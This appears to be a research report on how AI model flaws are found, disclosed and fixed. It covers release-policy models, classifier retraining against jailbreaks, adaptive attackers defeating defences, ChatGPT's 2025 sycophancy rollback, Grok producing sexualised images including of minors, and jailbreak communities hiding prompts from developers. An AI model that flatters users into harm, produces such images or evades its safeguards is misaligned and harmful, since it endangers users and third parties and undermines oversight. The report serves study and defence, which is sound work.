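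Most of these factors favour publishing software vulnerabilities, since patches are often easy to write and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the case for publishing AI research would often be weaker because AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. They cited criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open research, which could still outweigh the loss of security.

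Their conclusion applies less directly to flaws in a model itself. A jailbreak in a hosted model scores well on the last factor but may score badly on the availability of a solution. A jailbreak in an open-weight model can score badly on both. The factors are therefore more useful for distinguishing these cases than for reaching a single verdict on AI.

### Who does restricting a model delay?

Both attackers and defenders can use a capable model once it is released. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) starts from the point that restricting a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency or a well-funced criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project probably has fewer options.

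Commey gives each group a substitute-acquisition rate, which measures how quickly its members find an adequate alternative while the original model is restricted. The rate is λ<sub>S</sub> for sophisticated adversaries and λ<sub>D</sub> for defenders, and the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ<sub>S</sub> is 0.95 and λ<sub>D</sub> is 0.70, so sophisticated adversaries wait an average of about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43.

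If early access counts for more than later access, restricting the model gives adversaries an overall advantage in access time exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. In that case, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, so the restriction delays defenders for longer.

Whether release favors defenders depends partly on how quickly each group would otherwise find a substitute for the model. Under the baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute after a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it would add somewhat more to defenders' expected capability at that point than to adversaries'. But casual misusers, who rarely look for substitutes, would gain almost the full benefit of the model. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes much faster than sophisticated adversaries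 do. With λ<sub>D</sub> at 1.5 and λ<sub>S</sub> at 0.2, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after a year as to defenders'.

Commey disagrees with Shevlane and Dafoe about what should count as a substitute. Commey counts models that competitors would release anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. Commey's approach suits a company that can't influence its competitors. But if every company reasons this way, each can correctly say that its own release adds little, even though the releases together add a great deal.

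### When does a head start work?

A developer could try to avoid the problem by giving defenders the model first. Landolt and colleagues modelled this choice for AI models that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas attackers only need a working exploit. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were hardly better off. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had the previous model, the frequency was 0.26 and defenders did much better.

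Landolt and colleagues put the best head start for defenders with Mythos Preview at about 24 weeks. That figure deserves little weight because five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the abilities of both sides. The direction of the result is more credible because it follows from the longer path that defenders have to take. But they assume that attackers can't get the new system, or anything equally good, until the head start ends.

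Commey drops that assumption. A head start is useful only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish this work and *τ* is the length of the head start in years, the chance of success is

[*μ* / (*μ* + λ<sub>S</sub>)] × [1 − exp(−*τ* × (*μ* + λ<sub>S</sub>))]

Here too, defenders are racing adversaries. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a head start succeeds only about 11% of the time, whether it lasts one year or has no limit. If defenders took less than five months on average, as in Commey's baseline, a one-year head start would succeed about 38% of the time. If adversaries also needed the baseline's 1.05 years, it would succeed about 70% of the time. Giving defenders more time therefore can't replace helping them work faster, by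 paying for patches or including the maintainers whose software most needs protection. The formula also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders and patches that don't work, so the real chance of success could be lower.

### Why no release policy wins everywhere

Commey compared four policies in 2,048 scenarios with different assumptions about attackers, defenders, benefits and lasting harm.

| Policy | Share of scenarios where it came first | Conditions that favour it |
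|---|---|---|
| Hosted or otherwise controlled access | 18.3% | Severe casual misuse and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes |
| Head start for defenders, then public release | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from eventual broad access |
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Very little casual misuse |

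Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because many casual misusers won't bother to. But the safeguards also obstruct some legitimate defensive work. In the baseline, they deter 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. If misuse is already rare, the obstruction can do more harm than the deterrence prevents.

The percentages depend on which scenarios Commey included, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of scenarios with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range. Of the 642 scenarios where the head start came first, 118 were practically ties.

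The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of adversaries did. Controlled access ranked first in 31.5% of the quarter of scenarios with the smallest benefits and 6.5% of the quarter with the largest. Its share was 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Two people could therefore agree completely about a model's security risks and still disagree about releasing it.

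Better data could narrow the disagreement about security. Commey lists several quantities that nobody has yet measured well enough to use in such a model, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who would act only after a public release.

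## Can a flaw in a model be fixed?

In the race model, a fix takes *F* weeks and then works. Fixes for AI models range from an extra sentence of instructions to months of new training, and most reduce the attack success rate without bringing it to zero. The value of an outsider's report therefore depends on which fixes the developer has available.

### Types of fix

A company that hosts a model can change the model's instructions, the filters around it, who can use it, or the model itself. The speeds in the table are only rough guides.

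| Fix | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Cases where the model follows the new instructions | May alter answers to unrelated requests |
| Retrain a classifier | Hours to days | The reported attack and many close variations | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Limit accounts or features | Minutes for one account, longer for a new rule | Only those accounts or features | Shuts out some legitimate users |
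| Roll back to an older version | Hours to days | Flaws that the latest update introduced | Loses the update's improvements |
| Further safety training | Weeks to months | Possibly broad, but hard to predict | May cause needless refusals or merely hide the flaw |
| Full retrain | Months | Potentially the broadest | Very expensive, and the new model may have new flaws |

The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Changing it requires no training, but the model may misread the new instructions or a jailbreak may override them. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) replaces handwritten instructions with a short prefix learned from examples. It reports large reductions in toxic, biased and harmful answers from a prefix that adds only 0.003% to the model's parameters. Such a prefix could serve as a stopgap between major releases,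 but it is unclear how well it would work against attackers who adapt to it.

Retraining a classifier is also fairly quick, because a classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates its own classifier. Staff confirm that a new kind of harmful request is getting through and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 similar training examples, half of them harmless, and the retraining concentrates on those that the current classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence. The retrained classifier goes into service only if it does well on the new threat and nearly as well as before on earlier ones. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by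 hand.

The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. Its response times exclude the period before anyone noticed a threat and the review before release. The classifier checks only single requests and replies, so it can miss an attack that is spread over a long conversation.

Retraining a classifier can reduce false positives as well as misses. Sangfor's original classifier blocked 67% of the harmless requests in a test for one new kind of jailbreak. After the update for that threat, it blocked under 2% of them and caught slightly more of the harmful requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a similar improvement at Anthropic. In early tests, the classifiers on its publicly available model Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on the previous version. Anthropic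 considers the new ones just as robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks did little for safety.

Suspending an account takes effect immediately, but the developer has to notice the misuse first, and the flaw remains for everyone else. Noticing misuse is difficult when a business customer has arranged for the developer not to keep its conversations. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic began a public test in November 2026 of a tool that looks for misuse spread across many of these customers' requests while the data stays in their own cloud.

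Developers can also reserve risky features for verified users, which slows down some of the people who repair flaws. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer complains that safeguards stopped the work after Claude had fixed one security problem in the engineer's own product. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to hand over an identity document and wait several business days. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of security teams responding to live attacks. Both writers want fewer restrictions, and neither measures how often this happens.

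A rollback is useful when an update caused the problem. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluations found that an April 2025 update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A rollback can't remove a flaw that was already in the older version, and it may bring back flaws that the update had corrected.

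Further safety training changes the model's weights, usually by showing it examples of harmful requests and suitable answers. This takes longer because the developer has to retrain a large model and check that its other abilities haven't suffered. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that light retraining often fails to remove a vulnerability and sometimes teaches the model to hide it better. A flaw that has only become harder to trigger can look fixed to the person who reported it.

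A developer who retrains a model from scratch can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but it works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but discarded many harmless documents. A failed filter is a bigger problem, because developers may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run and have to repeat the run.

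### Why one repair seldom covers the whole family

A product bug is usually a mistake in identifiable code. If a login page fails to check a password, a programmer can add the check for everyone who logs in. A model has no equivalent line of code for refusing a kind of request. Training on a reported jailbreak changes the model's response to that prompt and to some similar ones, but a differently worded request may still get through, and the developer can't tell from the weights how far the change extends.

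Flaws in AI products include both kinds. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that most vulnerabilities that seem to involve a language model are ordinary software weaknesses, such as authentication errors. Programmers can patch these like any others. The paper also tested AI repair tools on vulnerabilities that attackers exploit through the model's behaviour. Across 20 combinations of tool and model, first-attempt success was 10.8% lower on average than for ordinary vulnerabilities. The tools repaired the code around the model, so the difference doesn't show how much harder it is to repair the model itself.

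The best evidence that one example can help correct a whole family of jailbreaks comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many similar prompts, and retrained a classifier on them. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks using the same strategies, but only about 15-fold for variants that the classifier hadn't seen. Filters that looked for patterns in the text also did well on familiar attacks, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did.

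A 15-fold reduction is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. Suppose a family of attacks originally worked 60% of the time. A 240-fold reduction would leave a success rate of 0.25%, and a 15-fold reduction would leave 4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once after the 240-fold reduction and an 87% chance after the 15-fold reduction. Peng and colleagues also wrote their variants in advance, so the test doesn't include an attacker who studies the repaired system and looks for attacks that still work.

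Even a fix that works well against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Ming and colleagues scored each version of Sangfor's classifier out of 100, counting both missed attacks and false positives. The first update raised the score on the jailbreak it targeted from 73 to 97, and on an independently produced version of that jailbreak from 75 to 94, so the classifier had learned more than the wording of its examples. But the score on another kind of jailbreak stayed almost unchanged, at about 57. Four more updates for other threats raised that score only to 69, and an update targeting the second jailbreak then raised it to 97. Similarly, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked a reported jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", but that figure applied only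 to that technique.

Sometimes the better response is to redesign the safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two classes of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which checked requests and answers separately. They built a classifier that judges each answer together with the request behind it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, a little under half the rate. Four jailbreaks of the old design each got answers to every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one jailbreak of the new design did so, after 100 hours.

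Further changes made the system cheaper and cut the share of ordinary traffic that it would block from 0.38% for the older system to 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the final version to answer every target question in detail. That result depends partly on who did the testing, since testers in the bounty programme had also found no such jailbreak in an intermediate version, but outside experts found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

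Fixes also tend to be stronger where developers put more effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time some models resisted rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies attributed such gains to engineering investment, since more capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Outsiders may therefore report many flaws in areas where the developer has done little to strengthen the model.

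### Keeping up with jailbreaks that change

Developers also have to keep updating a classifier as new jailbreaks become popular. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a classifier goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones covering February to December 2023, when OpenAI and other companies were also changing their safeguards. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by combining different harmful requests with 76 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. They used archived vote counts to simulate which of these jailbreaks people would have tried each day. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online communities, and the harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations.

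A classifier trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week, using its own classifications of that week's prompts as labels. Over the whole period, this cut misses from about 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and having people label every prompt worked no better.

This self-training worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's classifier to recognise nearly all of the next week's. It was less reliable when the classifier started with only one week of labelled data. In that case, at a 1% false positive rate, the self-trained version missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a version without retraining.

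The data also leave out the period when a jailbreak was first gaining popularity, because the researchers treated the day with the most votes as its first appearance. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a developer could stop a jailbreak before many people had copied it.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or didn't design jailbreaks to get past it. This is plausible for people who copy a prompt from a website, but not for a determined attacker. The classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two automated attacks that weren't in its training data. A separate monitor, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could unlock other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79% of them. The monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, so it was better suited to alerting human analysts than to retraining the classifier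 automatically.

### When attackers adapt

Research on malware suggests that keeping a detector up to date and making it resist adaptive attackers are largely separate problems. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors over three years of changing software. Regular retraining on new samples restored much of their ordinary accuracy, but attackers without inside knowledge of the detector still succeeded about 88% of the time, and those with it succeeded 98% of the time. Training on malware designed to evade detection stopped nearly all these attacks but did little to keep the detectors up to date. Combining the two methods achieved both aims. Jailbreaks may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to treat the 0.3% miss rate in JailbreaksOverTime as a measure of security against skilled attackers.

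Tests on language models support this caution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that training against a fixed set of attacks fails quickly once attackers adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that this research got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and that a separate study got past all eight defences it tested. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

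Some newer classifiers train against an attacker that also adapts. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a classifier with an AI system that keeps generating new jailbreaks. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, more than any other classifier in the comparison. But each benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would perform against someone who keeps testing and adjusting an attack. The human testing by Cunningham and colleagues is better evidence on this because the testers could change their approach after each failure.

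A fix that a skilled attacker can eventually defeat may still deter casual misusers. If a jailbreak takes hours instead of minutes, a developer that hosts the model also has more time to notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

### Why the comparison with software breaks down

Zingg and colleagues argue that the security case for open-source software doesn't transfer to language models, even when the developer publishes the weights, training data and training code. One reason is that particular weights have no clear link to a model's behaviour, whereas a programmer can follow source code from an input to an incorrect result. The training data is also too vast to inspect closely. Many more people could therefore look at a model without anyone finding the cause of a flaw.

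Outsiders also can't reproduce the training. Users can rebuild some open-source programs from their code and compare the result with the published version bit by bit. Training a large model twice on the same data generally gives different weights, and few organisations could afford the second run. If a developer announced that it had removed poisoned documents and retrained its model, outsiders could test the new model's behaviour, but they couldn't confirm that its weights came from the cleaned data.

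Finally, a software patch often changes only a few lines, whereas for AI models Zingg and colleagues find no repair that is both light and robust. They argue that only retraining from scratch can make it certain that a particular vulnerability is gone. Even retraining can't guarantee safe answers in general, because a model can produce harmful text that wasn't in its training data.

Their argument is strongest for the weights themselves. It applies less to a hosted service, where the developer can repair the system without fully repairing the model. Sangfor's overnight classifier updates are a light but imperfect repair of this kind. Zingg and colleagues also accept that the many-eyes argument still works for the ordinary code used to prepare data and train a model, where reviewers can find a malicious script much as they would in any other program.

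They acknowledge that better tools could change their conclusions. Secure hardware could one day sign a record of the code and data that produced a set of weights, so outsiders would have to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only for small models and fine-tuning. Better scanners might also find backdoors in published training data.

These tools would mainly help people decide whether to trust a model. If a scanner found a backdoor, users could avoid the model, but the developer would still need a way to remove the backdoor. A robust light patch would help more with repair, because developers could act on outside reports without retraining the whole model. It would help hosted services and users of open-weight models who chose to install it, but wouldn't stop anyone from keeping the unpatched version.

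### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o because the model ran on servers it controlled. It cannot replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version or ask websites to remove the old one, which would make the old one harder to find, but people who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the release of weights as irreversible.

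A software company can make its program check for updates and stop working without them. Model weights are numbers that a separate program loads, so they can't contact the developer or install a correction. A user can run them without an internet connection and may never hear that a fix exists. If users have fine-tuned their copies, a patch for the original might not work or might undo their changes.

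Better ways of distributing updates would help with flaws that harm the user, such as prompt injection. They would do little about jailbreaks, because an attacker could keep using the old version even if everyone else updated.

The developer's last chance to correct every copy therefore comes before it publishes the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing the worst plausible misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. Casper and colleagues also recommend research on staged deployment, where the developer offers limited access before a full release. If the developer first opened a hosted version to the public, ordinary users could report flaws while it still controlled every copy. But some flaws appear only when people can alter the weights. Unless selected testers find these flaws before release, they will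 emerge only after the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

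## How fast are flaws fixed when ordinary users notice them?

In 2025, ordinary users came across serious flaws in two hosted chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. OpenAI withdrew a flawed ChatGPT update about five days after it started releasing it. The first restriction on Grok came 11 days after xAI learned that people were using it to make sexualised images of strangers, and five months later Canada's privacy regulator still wasn't convinced that the safeguards worked.

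### ChatGPT flatters its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them whether or not they deserved it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts one case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

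OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

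Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

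Users' ratings therefore helped cause the flaw, and users' reactions in the A/B test helped it get through testing. Complaints after the release were more useful, perhaps because people could explain what bothered them instead of only choosing thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI hasn't said when the first complaint arrived, but by Sunday 27 April its monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear.

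That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and would soon be complete for paying ones (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, adjust training and system prompts, and let more users test models before release. In the second account, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers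 and promised to announce even subtle updates. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

These changes address the reason OpenAI missed the flaw, so the complaints may have improved later releases as well as this one. But neither account includes measurements of flattery from before and after the rollback. Staff were already worried about sycophancy in the older version, so some of it may have remained.

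### Grok makes sexualised images of strangers

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X, a social network in the same corporate group. Users can mention the account under a post and ask it to edit a picture, and it replies in public. Grok gained this ability in spring 2025, and by May journalists were reporting that people were using it to remove women's clothes in photographs.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law, reports that on 23 and 24 December, xAI added a button that let people edit images they saw on X, including other users' pictures. The companies said they learned of the sexualised images and began investigating on 28 December. That day, Grok's account apologised for an image of two girls who appeared to be between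 12 and 16.

On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. By 3 January, the account had posted that xAI had found lapses in its safeguards and was urgently fixing them, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026).

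X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards by disguising their requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because many users got past the safeguards without disguising anything. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, documents cases in which users openly asked for sexualised edits of teenagers' photographs and Grok produced them.

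### How many images?

Three groups sampled the images that Grok posted on X.

| Source | Sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 3 million in 11 days |
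| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in underwear, swimwear or similar | None |

All three analyses used AI models to sort the images. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The higher estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, includes men and children and covers two more days. It also treats any picture of a person in swimwear as sexualised, even if the person had agreed to it, so it isn't a count of victims. But none of the samples includes images that people made privately on Grok's app or website. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful images there.

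The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if the AI sorted every image correctly, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found only 30 pictures of girls or very young women in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size, though mostly from earlier days.

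Other tools could already make such images, so the marginal risk is smaller than the total, but it still appears large. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with one of the biggest sites for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted more than 43,000 sexualised images on an average day, though a video takes more work to make than an edited photograph.

### Did the restrictions hold?

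X and xAI narrowed access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users can get images from Grok's public account | Paying users could still make sexualised edits, and others could use the edit button, app or website |
| 14 January | The public account no longer puts real people in revealing clothing | It still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the app and website still made sexual content |
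| By 19 March | Image generation on the app and website is for paying users only | Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June |

The restrictions reduced abuse on X. Follow-up sampling by AI Forensics, cited by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January. The total number of images also fell after the first restriction. But the restrictions applied mainly to X, where outsiders could see the images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that sexualised deepfakes were still on Grok's own platform. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it that the people shown hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal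 hate content* (2026), which doesn't date the test.

X and xAI could have acted sooner without a new safety technique by switching off the editing of people's photographs on 28 December and restoring it once the safeguards worked. That would have stopped the sexualised edits within hours or days, though it would also have stopped many harmless ones.

### What regulators did

The quickest official responses were blocks on Grok, by Indonesia on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X's second restriction. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* attributes X's change of course to pressure from European regulators.

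Formal decisions have taken far longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the UK case was still open in October with no finding, and that Ofcom can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The case also covers only part of the problem, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

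The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under a law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The case was still pending in December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. A separate EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week.

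The first conclusion came from Canada, where the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found in June that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies disagreed, arguing that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. Dufresne said his office lacked the power to enforce the law effectively, as IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reported.

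### Noticing was the easy part

| | ChatGPT's flattery | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Three days from the start of the rollout | Four or five days after the edit button appeared, but seven months after the first press reports |
| Time from noticing to first measure | Hours | 11 days |
| Time from noticing to full fix | About two days | No fix shown to be fully effective by June 2026 |
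| Harm in between | Flattering and sometimes dangerous advice, with no published count | An estimated 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images on X alone |
| Developer's motive to act | Users disliked the product | Legal risk and public anger, against record use of X |

Both developers knew about the problem within a week, if we count from the December button. This supports the part of the many-eyes argument about finding flaws. The large difference between them came afterwards, partly because OpenAI could simply roll back the update.

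The companies also differed in ways unrelated to the type of flaw. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company with more safety staff might have handled the same image problem much faster.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. A flaw that affects a few hundred people, or speakers of a language that the developer's staff don't read, may never reach the news, and the developer may take months to notice it or may never fix it. Publicity puts pressure on a company to act, so the typical flaw that users notice may take longer to fix than GPT-4o's flattery did. But a slow response can also make a case famous, as happened with Grok, and this biases the sample in the other direction. Calculating a reliable average would require developers' records of complaints and fixes, including the complaints they rejected.

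### Flaws that some users want

ChatGPT's flattery was largely a flaw that the people who encountered it wanted removed. Some users wanted Grok's sexualised images, however, and the harm fell mainly on other people. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok, for any purpose, came from someone other than the original post's author. Only 6% of the sampled images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

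Public attention has opposite effects on the two kinds of flaw. People who hear that a chatbot flatters its users may complain or trust it less, but hardly anybody tries to reproduce the problem. When the news is that a chatbot will edit photos to undress strangers, some people try it. Grok made this worse by replying in public, where anyone reading the thread could see both the request and the result. In the race model, this is like posting every find openly.

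A developer can also lose customers by fixing a flaw that some users want, while the victims may not use the product and so can't put pressure on the developer by leaving. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. The first restriction then left the feature available to paying users. Victims could report individual posts, but removing a post doesn't stop the model from making another. X told the Canadian regulator that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing abusive images after reports from users in Canada.

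The line between the two kinds isn't always clear. Users in the A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and some people would probably have been happy to keep it. If the flattery had been milder, there might have been no outcry, and it would have continued to get good ratings. A developer that relies on satisfied users to find flaws will tend to miss the ones they enjoy, so it also needs reports from the people affected and tests by outsiders who don't benefit from the behaviour.

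## What happens to jailbreaks shared in public?

People who weren't looking for flaws noticed ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's image editing. Others look for flaws on purpose and post jailbreaks on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord and on websites that collect prompts. Developers can read these posts too, but in 2023 the most effective public jailbreaks worked for months, and lightly reworded versions could get past the update that stopped most of them. Newer models resist nearly all jailbreaks posted publicly, though some people may be keeping their best ones private.

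### A year of public jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of these posts, *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, using three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on the labels that users had given them.

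Many of these jailbreaks were variations on one another. Shen and colleagues sorted them by wording into 131 families of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared such a family on two sources over 42 days. For the larger families, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt a jailbreak that works, while the others soon disappear. This resembles Raymond's account of debugging Linux, except that here people are improving the exploit.

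Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. A developer who watched the forums and deployed a fix within three weeks would therefore have protected against much of the later copying, though not against the forums' own members. But jailbreaks soon began to appear first on the websites too. From September 2023 the websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks, and some large families of related jailbreaks appeared only there.

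Some people tried to slow the spread. One family of jailbreak prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found members asking one another not to post the prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. These members wanted the flaw they had found to keep working, so they had no reason to tell the developer.

### Who takes part, and why?

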